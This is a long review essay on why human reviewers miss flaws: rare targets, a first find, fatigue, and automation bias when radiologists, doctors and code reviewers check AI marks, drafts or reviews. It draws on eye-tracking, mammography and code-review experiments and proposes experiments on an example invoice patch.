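*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is present. An observer who saw only that the search was short could mistakenly think the person had stopped after finding a target.

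*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true average shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to have the most extreme results, a sign of possible publication bias.

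### The same mammograms in two settings

Experienced readers also miss more when flaws are rare. Wolfe describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer. The researchers also added the same cases to a hospital's ordinary workload over many months, so that cancer remained rare. In that setting, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double the share they missed when cancer was common.

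*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared two readings of 758 screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital. Half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Radiologists had originally read them among thousands of mostly healthy exams. Other radiologists later read just these 758, without being told how many showed cancer. Both times, two radiologists read each exam, and it counted as flagged if either saw something suspicious.

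| | Ordinary screening | Cancer-enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| All exams flagged | 34% | 59% |
| Exams with cancer flagged | 64% | 84% |
| Healthy exams flagged | 4% | 33% |
| *d*′, calculated from these rates | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The radiologists who read the enriched set caught more cancers, but they also flagged about seven times as many healthy women. They were no better at telling women with cancer from healthy women, as measured by *d*′. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists gradually realized how common cancer was in the set and unknowingly lowered their threshold for flagging a case.

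Some of the difference could be because the two sets of radiologists had different habits. The original readers also knew about patients' earlier biopsies and reported symptoms, which could explain why their *d*′ was higher. The hospital experiment that Wolfe describes is better evidence that rarity itself causes more misses, but the Swedish figures show how much the number of flags can differ for the same images.

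### Feedback and bursts of frequent targets

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every item whether they were right made the shift towards "no" larger. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing.

When people sort items into categories without feedback, they can begin to include borderline items as clear examples become rare, a pattern called prevalence-induced concept change. This is the opposite of the shift seen in visual search, where people answer "no" more often as targets become rare. Withholding feedback in visual search has usually weakened or removed that shift without reversing it.

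Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and slowing their responses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms. In other work, letting searchers correct their answers removed the low-prevalence effect, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that this barely helped when the search was difficult.

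Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra targets have to come in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 screens of L-like shapes, 10% of which had a T. In one condition the researchers added a burst of 50 screens, half with a T. In another they scattered 50 screens with a T through the task. Students received feedback only on the added screens. Both methods helped them find more of the rare Ts by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students also took longer to say "no" to screens without a T, averaging 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76.

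The added targets mostly helped people find targets of the same kind. When students looked for both Ts and Os, extra Ts helped them mainly with Ts. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making people think such targets were common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit. Planted flaws might therefore help code reviewers find similar flaws but do little to help them notice a missing access check if none of the planted flaws resembled it.

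### Poor vigilance and missed second targets

People who do badly on a vigilance test also tend to miss more second targets. For his dissertation, Adamo gave 71 people several tests of attention. In the vigilance test, a letter flashed on a screen for 40 milliseconds every second, and people pressed a key whenever they saw an O among forward and backward Ds. Their hit rate fell from 79% in the first two minutes to 68% in the last two of a 12-minute session.

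The same people searched screens for dark and faint Ts. They found 92% of faint Ts that appeared alone, but 67% after finding a dark one. People with lower vigilance scores missed more faint Ts after finding a dark one (r = −0.57). After Adamo controlled for how quickly each person found faint Ts in general, the correlation was almost as strong (−0.54), and vigilance scores accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in misses.

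Adamo takes this as support for resource depletion, since finding a first target and staying vigilant for a long time might draw on the same limited attention. But the vigilance score measured a person's sensitivity over the whole session, not how far it fell, so the correlation is little evidence about tiring. He also didn't subtract each person's misses of faint Ts that appeared alone, so the correlation may only mean that inattentive people miss more faint Ts in general.

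### A bug on page 1 and another on page 9

Suppose the invoice patch fills ten pages. The bug that hides the latest invoice is on page 1, and the function that lacks the access check is on page 9. A reviewer reports the bug but doesn't notice that the access check is missing.

Satisfaction of search is one explanation. But the reviewer reached page 9 last, perhaps after an hour of reading, and people may give less attention to later files in any case. Security holes may also be so rare in this agent's work that the reviewer has stopped looking for them.

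A reviewer's false alarms don't show whether they stopped looking after the first flaw, because people can become reluctant to report flaws after a long session or when flaws are rare, as well as after a first find. A short reading time is ambiguous too, since people also search less when what they're looking for is rare.

An experimenter could tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time and measuring the hit rate for the missing access check.

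| Change | What a higher hit rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| Repair the bug on page 1 and leave the rest alone | Finding that bug had caused misses |
| Give reviewers page 9 when they are fresh, in patches with no bug on page 1 | Time on task had caused misses |
| Put access flaws in more of the other patches | Rarity had caused misses |

The second comparison should use the versions of the patch with no bug on page 1, because otherwise moving page 9 to the start would also mean that reviewers reached the hole before finding anything else. Reviewers should know enough about the patch to understand page 9 in either position. In the third comparison, the added flaws should be in patches that reviewers read before this one, so that they have time to learn how common such flaws are.

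The causes can combine, so more than one change could raise the hit rate. A tired reviewer, for example, may give up sooner after finding something. To test that, the experimenter could show both versions of page 1 to fresh and tired reviewers and check whether the bug lowers the hit rate more among the tired ones.

### When AI makes fewer mistakes

As AI output improves, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of the remaining flaws, even though fewer flaws get past them in total. In Wolfe's luggage figures, people miss 7% of targets when half the bags have one, so 35 targets get through in 1,000 bags. When only 1% of the bags have a target, people miss 30%, so 3 get through. Targets are 50 times rarer in the second case, but missed targets are only about 12 times rarer, because the higher miss rate cancels some of the benefit of safer luggage.

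Reviewers could also miss a larger share of flaws because the flaws become harder to see, as they would if a better model stopped making obvious mistakes first. A fall in the share of flaws caught in a company's records wouldn't by itself show that reviewers had become less careful.

It is unclear whether the low-prevalence effect keeps growing as flaws become very rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "no" grew roughly in line with the drop in prevalence, measured in percentage points. If that pattern holds, a fall from 2% to 0.2% should make little further difference, because it is less than two points. But the formula for making the fewest mistakes predicts a large further shift, because it depends on the odds that a target is present, which fall tenfold. Few experiments have tested rates below 1%, so it isn't yet clear which prediction is right.

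Code reviewers rarely learn about each flaw they miss, so the shift may be smaller than in laboratory studies that give feedback on every item. Some reviewers might even shift the other way and start reporting trivial style points as flaws once serious flaws become scarce.

Satisfaction of search, in which finding one flaw makes a reviewer less likely to find another, would happen less often if agents made fewer mistakes. Suppose the invoice bug and the missing access check each occur in 10% of patches, independently of each other. Then 10% of the patches with the missing check also have the bug. If a better agent makes each mistake in only 1% of patches, that share falls to 1%. The fall would be smaller if flaws cluster, as they do when an agent has misunderstood the whole request.

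## Automation bias in AI-assisted reading

Reviewers often start with a machine's marks already on the item. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to treat the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. Most of the evidence comes from radiologists reading medical images with AI help, though one experiment used AI-written messages to patients.

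Suppose the company runs an automated checker over the invoice patch before a person reviews it. The checker marks a harmless line as a security risk, and the reviewer believes it and sends the patch back. Accepting a wrong suggestion like this is an error of commission. The reviewer makes an error of omission by approving the function that lacks the access check because the checker didn't mark it. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* applies the terms to mammography (breast X-rays), where diagnosing cancer in a normal image is an error of commission and missing a real cancer is an error of omission. Williams used the same two terms for flaws in a text, but here they describe the reviewer's mistakes.

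Only errors of omission resemble satisfaction of search, and they resemble it most when the checker has marked a different flaw. If the checker marks the missing invoice but not the security hole, the reviewer starts with one flaw already found. A reviewer who overlooks the hole when the checker has marked nothing has no first find, and may just have trusted the checker.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

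Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each image came with a suggested category that the researchers said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
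|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged over 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they did better than the other groups but still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

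Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how well the radiologists would have classified those 12 without one. The 12 may have been harder than average, though that probably can't explain a 60-point gap. The radiologists also gave only one category per mammogram, so the experiment can't show whether they overlooked a second abnormality.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, in 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. The radiologists read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI tool and once without. Half the scans had at least one false mark. The radiologists were told to look at the marks before the scan itself.

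False AI marks influenced the three least experienced radiologists most. Without AI, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements of the places the AI wrongly marked. With the marks, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places, up from 9. Three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certain judgements to 14, and the three most experienced stayed at 19.

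The AI also helped the inexperienced radiologists most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Across all nine radiologists, the share of aneurysms found rose from 88% to 97%, and the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136.

Kim and colleagues estimate that about 2% of people have an aneurysm, and they cite AI tools that detect 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clear 83.5% of healthy scans. At those rates, about nine in ten of the scans that the AI marks in ordinary practice would be healthy.

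Radiologists may also act on a mark they don't believe. Two said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for a marked spot because of the legal risk, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. An extra report can therefore come from caution about the consequences, and a missing one can come from reluctance to report something the radiologist saw.

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists weren't worried about this, because they assumed the manufacturer had designed the tool to miss very little. That belief could lead them to search less carefully where the tool has marked nothing. However, one comment collected in the study was that very experienced radiologists who find an aneurysm look more carefully for others, the "opposite of 'satisfaction of search'". This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the habit would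 be sensible if aneurysms tend to occur together.

### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, the readers read the same cases with AI marks. To test both kinds of AI mistake, the researchers had included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases in which it marked something harmless.

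For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

False marks did not have the effect they had in the two earlier studies. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly marked cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did when the AI displayed three marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, so perhaps the readers took the low scores as reassurance.

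Everyone read without AI first, so a change in the readers between rounds could also explain the results. If they had become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women even without the AI. A fall in the hit rate for cancers the AI marked correctly would support this explanation. Giving half the readers the AI in the first round would have tested it more directly.

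The changes in eye movements were small. When the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. When it marked something harmless, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from the study reporting that correct AI output did not change how the readers looked at the images.

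Readers typically spent 25 seconds on a case with no visible marks. In that time, the lower rate would reduce the total by less than one fixation, which can hardly explain why they missed so many more cancers. They may have looked in different places, or looked at the cancer and dismissed it. We can't tell which from the number and length of fixations, because neither shows where the readers were looking.

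The AI could have missed a cancer by marking nothing or by marking only a harmless area. Only the second gives the reader something like a first find, but a single hit rate for all 14 cancers doesn't separate the two.

### How much of the image readers search

In another eye-tracking study, Drew and colleagues (2012) examined computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas in an image. Ridley reports in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that people using CAD searched less of each image, spending much more time on the marked areas and less on the rest. They found more of the marked targets but missed more of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a study of mammogram search, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) also found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass if it was outside the marked area.

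The software's marks seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the image, much as the added nodules did in the 2013 experiment with CT scans.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, found that radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, yet detected cancer more accurately. The researchers describe this search as more efficient. Looking mainly at marked areas saves time when the marks are right, but it makes an unmarked cancer easier to miss.

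Cancer was far more common in that study's images than in ordinary screening, which can itself change how people search. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe called the improvement "modest" and recommended testing the software where cancer is rare.

Software marks don't always narrow the search. In a small chest X-ray study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw boxes around suspicious areas reached the abnormalities sooner and looked at them for longer. They also spent more time on each image and looked at more of the lungs. The effect may depend on the task or on how the software displays its marks.

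### When the machine makes the first find

Two experiments directly tested how CAD affects satisfaction of search. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007) used an idealised version of the software that never made a mistake. Sixteen readers saw 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The software marked every nodule. Half of the X-rays also had a real abnormality, which the software did not mark.

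The readers were still less accurate at detecting the real abnormalities when the nodule was present. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.68 to 0.65, which was significant on a one-sided test (p < 0.05). This loss did not differ significantly from the loss in an earlier experiment without marks (p = 0.52). The readers reported more nodules than in that experiment, but they seemed more reluctant to report anything else (p = 0.052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the readers may have searched less for the other abnormalities.

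A mark therefore doesn't seem to protect readers from the effect of a first find, even though it saves them the effort of finding the nodule. It's less clear whether the mark itself did any harm, because the nodule and the mark always appeared together and either could have caused the loss. The comparison with the earlier experiment is also too indirect to rule out a modest difference.

*Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) reports a different result. Fifteen radiologists in training read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of which had subtle nodules. Other abnormalities did not make them worse at detecting the nodules, so there was no satisfaction of search for the software to reduce. Schartz and colleagues suggest that the trainees found too few nodules to begin with for a further drop to show.

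In a later session, simulated CAD marked the nodules. The trainees detected nodules much more accurately with the marks, and they were no worse at detecting the other abnormalities, which were not marked. They also detected nodules more accurately in a session that had no marks but left out the scans with other abnormalities. Part of the benefit of the marks may therefore have come from the trainees knowing what to look for.

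The two results can both be right because the experiments made different comparisons. The X-ray experiment added a nodule together with its mark, and detection of other abnormalities got worse. In the CT experiment, the nodules were already there and only the marks were added, and detection of other abnormalities stayed the same. Perhaps the loss comes from having another abnormality present, and marking it makes little difference. However, the trainees had seen the scans with other abnormalities in an earlier session, and this practice could have hidden a small drop in detection.

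For the invoice patch, an experimenter could separate these effects by measuring how often reviewers find the security hole under different conditions. Breaking the invoice list without using a checker would measure satisfaction of search. Leaving the list intact but telling reviewers that a checker had found nothing would measure their trust in the checker. Having the checker mark the broken list would show whether a flaw found by a machine is more or less distracting than one reviewers find themselves. It could be less distracting because reviewers don't have to work it out, or more distracting because they assume the checker has covered everything else.

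### Finding more overall

AI often raises the total number of abnormalities that doctors find. A week after the mammography study by Taib and colleagues appeared in the journal *Radiology*, the same journal published one in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes the two as pointing in "opposite directions", but they are compatible. The effect on the overall hit rate is:

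change = *m* × gain on marked cancers − (1 − *m*) × loss on unmarked cancers

Here *m* is the share of cancers that the AI marks. Suppose readers' hit rate falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI misses, as in Taib's experiment. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, this loss lowers the overall hit rate by 3.2 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the marked cancers offsets it. If the AI marks only 60%, the gain has to be about 21 points.

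The best evidence of an overall benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI did not cause more false alarms. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%.

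The trial is strong evidence for that way of using AI, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. The AI also decided which mammograms needed two radiologists instead of one. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that radiologists first read each image without marks, so they could search it before the AI could influence them.

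In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. This standard score for colonoscopies counts each such patient once, however many adenomas doctors find, so it would be the same if they missed every adenoma after the first. AI can therefore improve the score without making doctors any better at finding further adenomas.

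A benefit in a controlled study also doesn't guarantee one in practice. Pesapane recalls that American clinics widely adopted CAD for mammography, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

The evidence for text is weaker than for images. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% without it. The model scored 92% by itself, so the doctors may have followed it too little rather than too much. In another trial, doctors trained to use AI still followed wrong advice from a language model.

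### Errors in AI-drafted messages

When AI writes the draft, the whole text is its suggestion, and nothing marks which parts are doubtful. A reviewer can make an error of commission by accepting a false sentence, or an error of omission by failing to add something the AI left out.

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch such errors in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts had errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

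PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI drafts, including four with errors. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

These results fit automation bias but don't establish it. No doctors answered the same messages without a draft, so we don't know how many would have overlooked the possible clot anyway. Biro and colleagues also suggest that the doctors may have been less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error.

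The experiment measures how often doctors miss errors in general, not how often they miss a second error after finding a first.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, while at least 65% missed each error. For each faulty draft, then, at least four of the 20 doctors must have made edits and still left the error in. If they were correcting something they saw as a flaw, they may have stopped checking once they had fixed it. But they may only have been adjusting the tone or adding a greeting, and might have missed the error even if they had found nothing to change.

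## Code reviewers who are shown a first flaw

Code reviewers often open a patch that already has comments from a colleague or an automated tool, so they know of one flaw before they start searching. Two experiments tested how this affects the search for other flaws. In one, a single comment from a colleague did no clear harm and sometimes helped. In the other, reviewers who started from a review by GPT-4 concentrated on the lines it mentioned and caught no more of the planted flaws than reviewers working alone. People wrote the code in both experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about reviewing AI-written code.

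### One comment from a colleague

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to each review one of two short Java patches online. Each patch had three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The instructions were to find as many bugs as possible as quickly as possible, and to ignore style and design.

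In the first patch, the comment warned that the code would crash if its input was null, meaning the value was missing. Reviewers rarely look for this bug because they expect other parts of the program to check the input first. In the second patch, the comment pointed out a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, a corner case in which an unusual input makes the code give a wrong answer.

| Bug still to find | With the comment | Without it |
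|---|---|---|
| Patch 1, same type (null input) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Patch 1, different type (corner case) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Patch 2, same type (corner case) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Patch 2, different type (null) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Four in five of the developers who found the second null-input bug after seeing the comment said the comment had strongly influenced them. It seems to have reminded them of a kind of bug they would otherwise have ignored, much as extra Ts helped people find rare Ts in the letter searches.

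If the comment also created a perceptual set, developers who saw it should have missed more bugs of the other type. They did, by 16 percentage points in one patch and 5 in the other, but neither difference is significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. They argue that even a much larger experiment would have found only a trivial effect.

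The figures don't justify that much confidence. With the two patches combined, the average loss is about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 30-point loss to a 9-point gain. The comment may have had no effect on finding other bugs, or it may have caused a loss of about 10 points, as an easy face did in the forest experiment.

The researchers also excluded anyone who wrote nothing and finished within five minutes, since such people might not have taken the task seriously. This rule could also have removed some developers who stopped because of the first flaw, such as those who read the colleague's comment, decided it was reason enough to send the patch back, and left.

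### A full review from GPT-4

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed whole programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, with one to seven planted flaws each. Some flaws were untidy code, and others were serious bugs, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

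The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first they started from scratch, in the second from a GPT-4 review whose comments they could keep, edit or delete, and in the third from a review that named every planted flaw. The researchers wrote this third review themselves, had GPT-4 rephrase it and presented it as automatically generated.

| | From scratch | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
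|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that the reviewers, taken together, commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues in the GPT-4 review. Most of the extra issues in their final reviews were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The issues GPT-4 added averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted flaws.

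The GPT-4 reviews already named an average of 42% of the planted flaws, so developers who started from them can't have found many others. As a rough estimate, suppose they kept 89% of the planted flaws that GPT-4 had named. Their hit rate for the flaws it had missed was then:

(50 − 0.89 × 42) ÷ 58 = 22%

Developers who started from scratch found half of the planted flaws. If they also found half of the flaws that GPT-4 missed, then starting from GPT-4's review cut the detection rate for those flaws by more than half. But the flaws GPT-4 missed were probably harder for people too, which would make the drop smaller. The estimate also mixes a median with averages. A fairer test would compare the two groups on only the flaws that GPT-4 missed.

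The developers' comments also suggest that they searched more narrowly when they had the GPT-4 review. Each developer commented on about as many lines with the review as without it, but developers who had it were more likely to comment on the same lines as each other than those who started from scratch. They may still have read other lines and found nothing to say about them.

Reviewers took longer on average with the supplied reviews, although the differences weren't significant. They spent some of that time reading and checking the supplied comments, so, as with X-rays, we can't tell from the total how long they spent searching for anything new.

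Some evidence suggests that developers kept searching after being shown flaws. Those who received the complete review kept the planted flaws it named, about four per program, and added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. Those who started from scratch reported 7.7 issues, about two of them planted, so they also found between five and six others. Starting with four genuine flaws doesn't seem to have reduced the number of other issues developers reported, though many of these were minor.

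Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small to detect real differences. They estimate that the odds of reporting a planted flaw with the GPT-4 review are between half and twice the odds without it. For a developer who would find 50% of the flaws alone, that means finding anywhere from 33% to 66% with the review. The equal medians therefore don't rule out a substantial benefit or loss.

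### How both results can hold

The results of both experiments are so uncertain that they may not conflict. But there are also good reasons to expect a full AI review to affect people differently from one comment by a colleague.

A single comment from a colleague gives a reviewer little reason to think the rest of the patch is sound, because the colleague may have only glanced at it. The GPT-4 reviews typically listed nine issues and looked complete, so a reviewer could assume the remaining lines were fine. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an industry study of an AI review tool, one survey respondent feared that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it", which would be automation bias.

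Nine issues also take longer to check than one. A developer who has spent 15 minutes deciding whether the AI is right may feel the review is nearly done, even though most of that time went into a few parts of the program.

The amount of code matters too. In a short patch, a reviewer can deal with the comment and still read every line. With a 500-line program, the reviewer has to choose where to look closely, and it is easy to choose the places the AI commented on.

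The experiments differed in all these ways, so we can't tell which difference matters most. An experimenter could find out by giving reviewers the same program with either one comment or nine, and telling some that the comments came from a colleague and others that they came from an AI. If nine comments from a colleague narrowed the search as much as nine from an AI, trust in machines would not be the main cause.

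### When reviewers find the first bug themselves

Neither experiment used a matched design. All the reviewers of a given program were given the same flaws, and only the comments differed. For the invoice patch, this would mean giving everyone both the missing invoice and the security hole, but giving only half of them a comment about the missing invoice. The others might notice the missing invoice themselves and be just as distracted by it. The two groups would then find the hole equally often, even if knowing about the missing invoice had made both worse at finding it.

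The main comparisons therefore measure the effect of pointing out a flaw to reviewers, not the effect of their finding one unaided. Spadini and colleagues briefly checked whether developers who had found one bug were more or less likely to find a second, and saw no significant difference.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on file order, provides a more detailed check. The researchers asked 106 developers to review a Java change with five files, without telling them that the first and last files each had a planted bug. Because of one bug, some customers didn't get a discount that the documentation promised. Because of the other, British customers were charged the wrong amount for shipping: a missing "break" command let the program run on into the next calculation. The researchers swapped the two files for about half the developers.

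Developers found the discount bug 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% of the time when it was in the last (p = 0.011). For the shipping bug, the difference was not significant (52% and 43%). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the shipping bug is a familiar pattern that a tired reviewer can still recognise, while finding the discount bug requires comparing the code with its documentation. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of the developers didn't think the position of the bugs had affected them.

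Fregnan and colleagues found no sign that finding the bug in the first file affected whether developers found the one in the last (p = 0.888). Of the 60 developers who found the first bug, 26 (43%) also found the last one, compared with 16 (35%) of the 46 who missed the first.

This is useful evidence against a large loss, but differences between reviewers could mask a small one, because careful reviewers tend to find both bugs and hasty reviewers tend to miss both. Suppose half the developers are careful and have a 70% chance of finding each bug, while the rest have a 30% chance. If finding the first bug had no effect on finding the second, 58% of those who found the first would find the second, compared with 42% of those who missed the first. The actual gap was about 8 points rather than 16, so with this mix of developers, finding the first bug would have lowered the chance of finding the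 second by about 8 points.

We don't know how much the developers differed in care, so the 8 points are only an illustration. To measure the loss, the experimenters would have needed a third version of the change with no bug in the first file. With that version, they could also have measured how much worse developers do on the last file just because it comes last.

### Comments and later bug fixes

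Later files also received fewer comments in real projects, according to a study by Fregnan and colleagues of 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. This remained true after they accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. However, fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers missed more bugs.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for bugs that had escaped review in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. If the next change to a file included a bug fix to that file, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth, so position made only a small difference.

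Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any particular file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. But files later needed a fix about as often in small pull requests as in the largest ones: over 60% did in pull requests with two or three files, compared with 35.1% in those with ten and over 59% in those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, while very large ones spread their attention too thinly.

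Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later. Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after adjusting for pull request size. Satisfaction of search could produce this pattern if reviewers commented on one flaw in a file and then overlooked another. But difficult files attract more comments and have more bugs, so the pattern could arise even if comments prevented bugs.

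Suppose a project has 100 difficult files and 100 easy ones. Without comments, 80% of the difficult files and 40% of the easy ones would need a later fix, and a comment lowers each figure by 10 points. Reviewers comment on half of the difficult files but only a tenth of the easy ones. The totals are then:

| | Difficult files needing a fix | Easy files needing a fix | All files needing a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
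| With comments | 35 of 50 | 3 of 10 | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Without comments | 40 of 50 | 36 of 90 | 76 of 140 (54%) |

The files with comments need more fixes overall, even though every comment made a fix less likely.

The measure of missed bugs is also rough. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in developers' descriptions of their changes. A later fix may also address a bug that wasn't in the code the reviewer saw. More than half of all the files counted as having a missed bug, which suggests that the measure includes much routine repair work. File order isn't random either, because most review tools list files alphabetically and projects often give similar kinds of files similar names. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

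### Newer tools and newer experiments

AI reviewers have improved a lot since Tufano's experiment. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 open-source pull requests, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier.

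These bugs differ from Tufano's planted flaws, so 71.9% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 42%. But the earlier estimate can illustrate what a better tool might do. If the AI named 72% of the flaws, and reviewers still kept 89% of those and found only 22% of the rest, their overall hit rate would be:

0.89 × 72% + 0.22 × 28% = 70%

That is well above the 50% that developers found alone, so a good enough AI review can help even if reviewers neglect everything it leaves out. However, the agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that require understanding code elsewhere in the project, and much worse on one company's private code. A reviewer who relies on the AI's comments would be most likely to miss flaws in these cases, perhaps including a security hole like the one in the invoice patch.

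People and AI tools can also notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. It also raised many others, about 40% of which were meaningful. A reviewer could therefore learn something new from its review, but one who looked only at the lines it mentioned might miss most of what people usually notice.

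It isn't clear whether people using the newer tools still search as narrowly as Tufano's developers did. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often reviewers of AI-written code miss a second flaw after finding or being shown a first. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* was still calling for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests.

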